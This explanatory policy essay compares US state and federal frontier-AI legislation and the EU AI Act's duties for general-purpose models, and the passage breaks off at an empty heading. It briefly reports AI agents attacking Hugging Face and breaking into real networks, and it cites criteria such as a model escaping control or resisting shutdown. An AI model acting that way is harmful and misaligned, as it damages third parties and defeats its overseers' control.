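California and New York both considered banning unsafe releases but dropped the idea, which suggests that such a rule is hard to pass. Their remaining rules still go further than federal law. In California, for example, it is illegal for a large developer to release a model without publishing a summary of its risk assessments.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards promised in its framework. OpenAI denied it, and the two sides disagreed about what the framework's wording required. The Midas Project could not sue, because only the attorney general can. The episode shows a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves. Companies have an incentive to write vague rules, which are easier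 to follow than precise ones.

State attorneys general may find older laws more useful for now. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* describes coordinated lawsuits that eight of them filed against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The attorneys general accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it accelerated safety testing. Their suits rely on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, which have no compute threshold and do not require the states to show a catastrophic risk.

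### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, about ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In the order, printed in the Federal Register, Trump asks officials to work with Congress on a single national standard. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, the standard would override conflicting state laws while protecting children, copyright and communities. When federal law overrides state law, it is called preemption.

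Without waiting for Congress to pass a standard, Trump told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and the Justice Department to challenge them in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws.

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. Its "sole responsibility", she wrote in a memo quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026), is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, it can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules override it, or that it is illegal for some other reason. (The task force is separate from one that the department created in November to police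 the misuse of AI, covered by Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.)

The federal effort has not mainly targeted frontier safety laws so far. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination", which concerned AI systems that disadvantage people in decisions such as hiring. Colorado has since repealed the law. An administration proposal in July still singled it out, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

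### What an order can do without a statute

Under the Constitution, federal statutes and agency rules that rest on them take precedence over state law, but an executive order that merely announces a policy does not. Companies therefore still had to obey SB 53 the day after Trump signed his order. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force does not by itself displace any state law. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, says in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that without Congress, the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge such laws or punish states for them.

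Weiser is right about punishment but slightly overstates his point about challenges, since the Justice Department can sue a state when it has its own legal ground. Such a ground is hard to find against the frontier laws. To argue that federal rules already override them, the department would need to point to a federal rule that conflicts with them, and the federal approach to frontier models is voluntary. A developer can take part in the June order's review and publish a report in California without violating the terms of either.

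Challenging state AI laws under the Commerce Clause is also difficult. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, although most of the pork sold there came from other states. Under that ruling, a state law is not invalid just because companies elsewhere have to change what they do. SB 53 treats out-of-state developers no worse than those in California, so a court would probably need evidence of a very large burden on interstate trade to strike it down.

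A free speech challenge may be more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions about its own products. California would answer that test results and safety procedures are facts about a product, which governments have long required companies to disclose. The outcome is hard to predict, and a ruling against the requirement to publish reports might not affect the requirement to submit confidential ones.

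The administration can use the broadband money to put pressure on states without winning in court. AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes the threatened funds as part of the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme, to which Congress gave about $42 billion. An agency can attach conditions to a grant only if Congress allowed them, and states would argue that a programme for rural internet connections has nothing to do with AI safety. But a lawsuit takes time, and a poor state that needs the money may drop a bill rather than sue, though California can afford to resist more easily than most.

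### The failed moratorium

Only Congress could displace the state laws outright, and it has repeatedly declined to. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, after Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected along with Democrats. Supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill shortly before Trump issued his order.

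The 2025 proposals would have blocked state rules without replacing them with comparable federal ones. Newer proposals tend to offer federal rules in exchange for limits on state ones. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, pairs duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development.

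### One standard or several

Trump argues for a single standard, saying that companies cannot build AI if they need "50 different approvals from 50 different states" and that the delay would give China the lead. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the order would help the government resist "the most onerous and excessive state regulation". Lawyers who advise developers also worry about differences between states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an emerging patchwork.

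The complaint has some merit for AI regulation in general, because Broadband Breakfast counts at least 38 states with laws on subjects such as transparency and bias. It is much weaker for frontier safety, where only three states have laws. None of these laws requires an approval, and all three use the same thresholds and largely the same documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common regulatory model. A company can write one framework for all three states, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor, which is a small cost for a business with revenue above $500 million.

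Other arguments for federal rules are better. States have no access to the classified information that helps officials judge whether a model is dangerous, and no state has a testing centre like the one in the Commerce Department. A model released in California is also available in Ohio, so Californian legislators make policy for people who cannot vote for them. This matters little while state laws only require reports, but it would matter a great deal if one state could block a release, because the developer might have to withhold the model from the whole country.

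Many defenders of state law accept that Congress should act. Newsom stressed "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" in his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to deny funding for Trump's order.

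The main disagreement is therefore about whether Congress should remove state laws before a federal duty takes effect. If it removes them on the promise of a later federal duty, the public loses the only information about frontier models that developers must disclose, possibly for years. Companies would also lose much of their reason to support a federal law, since its benefit to them is uniform rules. Keeping the state laws until a federal duty starts places little burden on developers and preserves that incentive.

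The state laws already allow federal requirements to replace their own in some cases. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard for incident reports in place of its own. Illinois has a similar clause, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. Neither state could easily accept the White House accord, because these clauses require a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict.

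Congress could also choose something between full preemption and none. It could set a federal minimum and let states add to it. Or it could follow the Clean Air Act, which Mondaq cites as an example of preemption by statute. That act generally bars states from setting emission rules for new cars, but the Environmental Protection Agency can grant a waiver. A similar waiver for AI would let California try a stricter rule, such as requiring developers to hold back a model that fails a test, before Congress decided whether to apply it nationally. But a federal agency would grant the waivers, so an administration hostile to state rules could refuse every request.

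## The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of bills on frontier models, but none has become law. The bills differ mainly in who checks a model and who, if anyone, can stop its release. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

The mildest proposals add no duties for developers. Senate bill S. 3952, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools*, would have the federal testing centre develop voluntary standards. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in February 2026 with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and two other senators. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* is meant to improve coordination between agencies and industry.

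PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477* (2026) lists a June bill that would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, the sponsor of a separate bill on incident reporting thought it had a better chance on its own than in a larger package.

Some bills deal with what happens after a model has done harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents, as well as the AI Kill Switch Act, backed by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, the bill came out in July,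 shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The proposals below would all apply before release, at least in part.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the testing centre bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft ran to 269 pages and also covered AI's effects on the workforce. On July 23, the same six members introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

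The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the FRONTIER Act as the legislative text for one part of the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That part is evidently Title I, which covers transparency, outside verification and whistleblowers. The new bill omits the draft's whistleblower protections. It also omits the money the draft would have authorised for the testing centre, which FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* puts at $100 million a year.

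Obernolte and Trahan also changed which state laws the bill would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years, and defined development as anything a developer did before deployment. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date but is narrower, covering only disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk. The draft would have overridden a California law that requires summaries of training data, but that law would probably survive under the FRONTIER Act.

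### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, sorts developers into tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model. It must also tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas in California these count only if they cause death or injury.

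A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an auditor every year to check that it does, and register with the Commerce Department. By default, it must also send the department a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The framework has to meet federal minimum requirements, so vague promises would not be enough, though they might be in California.

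The draft's only test was $500 million in annual revenue. Spending is a better guide to who is building powerful models, but the new test has a gap because a developer must meet both conditions. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could spend $5 billion on a model, use it heavily in-house, and still not have to give Commerce any summaries of the risk.

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organisation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers. An auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot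 edit it first.

A model is "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard will be very hard to apply, because a verifier would have to estimate the chance that a model helps cause a disaster that has never happened, then weigh it against benefits that the developer will describe favourably. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same model, and the developer chooses which to hire. The Under Secretary can revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be unsafe, which gives verifiers some reason to be strict.

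The bill sets no penalty for a developer that rejects a verifier's recommendations. The developer must describe its response within 14 days, the verifier gives an opinion on that response, and the Under Secretary sees both. The Under Secretary's rules might require some corrective action, but the bill is unclear on this.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as the models change. Industry had complained about the auditing and data-sharing duties in the June draft's version of the scheme, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

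### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above a certain size. Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the disaster itself. The Secretary could therefore act against a model that might cause a catastrophe next year, although a court might decide that Congress meant something narrower by "imminent".

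The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days, during which courts can hear only constitutional challenges to it. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates one could face up to ten years in prison.

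Under Section 8, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to a real problem, since Commerce used a law written for exports to take Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. But the protection depends on officials being candid about their reasons. An administration that cited foreign espionage, for example, could argue that the section did not apply.

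### The gap in state law and Trahan's revision

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets of the preemption clause. The clause would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework, and the verifiers would start later still. During that year, no law would require a large developer to have a safety framework.

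The bill's wording may reduce the problem. It bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that an obligation from 2025 is not new, though the sponsors evidently did not intend that reading. State attorneys general could still sue under the federal law if they opted in.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had complained that the June draft turned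 the states' minimum into "a federal ceiling". The rewrite would largely meet that objection, but it might also lose the Republicans who joined to get a single national standard.

### Review by the government before release

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on September 18 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write the rules with the Defense Department and the NSA. Gottheimer thinks outside testers are useful but cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

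Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying a substantially modified one, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a single 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The June order's review also lasts up to 30 days, but it is voluntary.

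If the government misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but an understaffed NSA would let models through by default. American drug law once worked similarly. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected. To keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market, the official Frances Kelsey had to keep requesting more data to restart the 60 days. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress changed the law in 1962 to require the government's approval before a drug could be sold.

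Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing a year before Gottheimer. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer would have to take part before putting a covered system on the market. Congress Docket gives the threshold for a covered system as 10^26 operations, which the Secretary of Energy could replace with another definition if Congress approved.

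A developer that refuses to take part or to hand over what the department asks for would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not make release depend on the result. Its main purpose is to give Congress evidence for a permanent system of oversight, and it asks the department to draw up a plan for one. The bill would therefore restore and greatly extend the reporting requirements that ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, but it would give the government no new power to act on the information.

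### A duty of care, or a judge's order

Senate negotiators have discussed a broader approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

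A duty of care would cover dangers that Congress did not foresee, but it is vague, and companies might not know what it required until a court ruled after an accident. The power to block would be more useful before release, but the negotiators had not settled how strong it should be. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". The draft would override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

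Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) connects it to a June framework, which covered developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and admit outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of a listed kind to the department within 72 hours of finding it.

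Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model, and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model.

A judge is a better safeguard against political abuse than an official who serves the president, and Anthropic's experience in June explains why it would want a judge to decide. The company also has a commercial interest in making its models hard to stop. A judge would need to understand technical evidence quickly, and the high threshold would leave Commerce unable to act against a dangerous model that fell short of it.

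### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, a theoretical system that would outperform humans at most intellectual tasks. It would also halt work on certain advanced models until the government set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

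After that, companies would need authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models and approval to deploy them. The department could inspect models and order a dangerous one to be modified, disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill's effect depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list several criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models that companies already use, since AI agents broke into real networks in 2026. If a model had to meet all of them, a company might avoid the ban by removing one ability. The licensing part may be more useful than the ban, even for readers who share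 Sanders's fears, because officials could apply it to a particular model without first defining superintelligence.

### The proposals compared

The table shows the six proposals that would place duties on developers before release. A dash marks a term missing from public summaries.

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sanders-Casar bill |
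|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using over 10^26 operations, with more duties for big spenders | Developers of "covered foundation models" | Developers of the most advanced models | The largest developers, by AI revenue or research spending | Developers using over 10^26 operations | Developers of superintelligence and certain advanced models |
| Due before release | A public report, at the latest on the day | NSA access and information on training, tests and plans | Design meant to prevent catastrophe; testing under discussion | Risk tests, a safety plan and a public report | Participation in federal testing | Government approval |
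| Who reviews | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the biggest developers | The NSA | Disputed | Registered outside evaluators | The Energy Department | A new Department of AI |
| Who can stop a release, and on what finding | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | The NSA, until the developer carries out its recommendations | The government, for a model it judges unsafe | A federal judge, for a near-term risk of mass casualties or huge damage | Nobody, if the developer takes part | The new department, by refusing approval |
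| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million and prison for defying an emergency order | – | – | – | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; forfeiture |
| State law | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | – | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some rules on the same subjects | – | – |
| Status | In House committees; Trahan is revising it | In House committees | Under negotiation, no text by mid-September | Private draft | In a Senate committee since 2025 | In committee |

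### One model under three bills

Suppose a very large developer finishes testing a model on March 1 and plans to release it to the public on March 21. The tests show that the model can break into the control systems of power stations, and that its safeguards block most but not all requests to do so. Suppose each bill is in force, with all its rules and licences in place.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer does not have to show officials the test results on March 1, but its verifier can ask for them. If the verifier studies them and concludes on March 6 that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce by March 9. If the Secretary then issues a provisional order on March 10, the release cannot go ahead.

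That order expires on April 24 at the latest. The developer has until March 20 to ask for a hearing, and if it waits until then, the Secretary has until April 19 to decide. That leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order issued on April 20 would keep the model off the market until July 19, but it would also allow the developer to argue its case in court.

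If the verifier decides on March 6 that the safeguards are inadequate but the danger is not imminent, it has until March 13 to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer then has a week to reply, and the verifier has another week to give its opinion on the reply. That opinion is due by March 27, six days after the model goes on sale, and nobody has the power to delay the release.

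If the NSA receives a model on March 1, the American AI Security Act would give it until March 31 to finish its review, or April 30 with an extension. Releasing the model on March 21 would be illegal. If on March 28 the NSA recommends stronger filters and a period of restricted access, the developer must generally put both in place before release, even if nobody thinks a catastrophe is imminent. But if the NSA has not finished by April 30, the developer can release the model, however worried the reviewers are.

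Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator reaches the same conclusion on March 6 and tells Commerce by March 9. Government lawyers go to court on March 12. The developer can still release the model on March 21 unless the judge has blocked the release by then. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days, so a strong case would probably succeed in time. If the evaluator thinks the danger is serious but not near-term, Commerce has no grounds to ask for an order, and the release goes ahead.

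All three bills would probably stop the model in a clear emergency. When the evidence is worrying but incomplete, which is likely to be more common, only Gottheimer's bill gives officials time and a way to demand changes. But its review is tied to release, so it might not affect what the model does inside the company during March. Harm can occur during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and an emergency order could also stop it.

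### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms. Lau and colleagues give their majorities as at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was a large part of the campaign. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Anger about data centres probably explains much of that figure, so it is weaker evidence of demand for safety tests.

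The change may hurt the Senate draft most. In January, Thune will lose control of the Senate's schedule and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace Cruz and has not been part of Thune's talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles she published on October 7. Under them, NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and auditors would confirm compliance.

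Her principles go well beyond the voluntary standards she backed in February but do not settle how to enforce the rules. A committee aide suggested that government experts could test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, where security clearances matter, and outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. That division of testing is a sensible way to resolve the dispute between Klobuchar and Cruz.

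Other Democrats have plans. Mark Warner of Virginia, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to lead a testing process. Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain safeguards exist. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, is joining the House and favours independently verified safety standards with fines for violations.

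In the House, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has co-chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members. It intends to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems fail. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work. Such disputes often delay bills that most members support.

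Some of the largest developers now say they want federal rules. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation, and Anthropic has its own draft. Their support weakens the claim that binding duties would cripple the American industry. But companies can support regulation in general and still oppose the parts that would burden them most. Their positions on who can stop a release will therefore be more informative than their support for a law.

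President Trump can veto any of these bills. If every member votes, overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators just to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing in his June order and objected to a "blocker" on American AI, so he probably wouldn't sign the Sanders-Casar bill and might not sign even Gottheimer's.

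Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws, which gives Democrats something to trade. He might accept a bill with federal audits and emergency orders if it completely replaced the state laws. Trahan's revision may be better policy, but it would make a deal with him harder because it would leave stricter state laws in force.

Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president is reluctant to veto. Leaders of both parties already support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. The president might still veto such a bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields social media companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

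## The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

While Congress debates who should check frontier models, American developers that sell in Europe already have binding duties under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Companies must test their most powerful models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before release.

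The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### One model under the Act

According to Steptoe, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If an American company trained a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations, 300 times that threshold, and sold access to it in France, the model would qualify.

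It also falls into a stricter category for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Experts dispute whether that is a good threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the state's law does not cover this model.

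The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power well in advance, so the Commission should usually hear about a model before its training ends. The US government lost this kind of early notice when Trump revoked Biden's order. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the stricter category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent scientists.

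Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the company must record how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give this record to the AI Office on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open models don't have to keep the record or provide the explanation to businesses, unless their model has systemic risk.

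The duties closest to a safety test are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which is another name for red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
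- protect the model and the machines it runs on against cyberattacks

Article 55 does not say when a developer must evaluate its model. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. A company that tested its model only after releasing it would probably still lose in court, because it could hardly claim to have reduced risks it had not looked for.

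### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, so the Commission asked independent experts to turn it into something companies could follow. The result, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), came out on July 10, 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, who must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

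A signatory first writes a safety framework that describes the tests it will run during training and after release, defines tiers of risk, and lists the safeguards each tier requires. The company must set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, and it promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that limit. If our company wants to release its model on September 1, it must have approved the framework by August 18. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

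As in California, the company sets its own limit, but the Code is more specific about what a framework must contain, which makes a vague framework harder to defend.

In the model report, a company explains why it considers the risks of a particular model acceptable and includes its test results, its safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on sale. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the full report on a model released on September 1 might arrive on September 22. Officials therefore get a detailed account of the model too late to act on it before release.

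Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may get much less information than under California law, which requires a public report for every new frontier model.

### When a company can skip outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe" to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process. This exception is sensible for a small update, but it should rarely apply to a model that is more capable than any before it.

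The other exception applies if the company looked for evaluators early and could not find any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because few organisations can do the work and a company that offers poor terms may get no replies.

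The Code calls for evaluators to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and its internal activity, according to a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That is close to the 30 calendar days in Trump's June order, but under the Code evaluators have a written claim to the time and the access.

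### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from the moment a company learns that its model may have been involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
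| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The five-day deadline applies even if nobody is hurt, unlike California's rule on stolen weights.

### Who signed and what refusing costs

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the first list either.

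A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same duties. Under Articles 53 and 55, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", so it has to design its own method and persuade officials that it works. The Commission has said it may send such companies more requests for information and for access to their models. It also considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. These disadvantages are modest, and a company as large as Meta can manage them.

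### What the Commission can do instead of approving

The Commission can act once it suspects a problem. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the powers the Commission gained on August 2, 2026 let it demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the company must give the evaluators access.

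If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could owe €1.5 billion.

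*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the European Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers, such as fines, for cases where talks are not enough. That approach is reasonable for a missing document but poorly suited to a dangerous model, because customers could be using the model for weeks while officials read the report, ask questions and arrange their own tests.

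### The first months of enforcement

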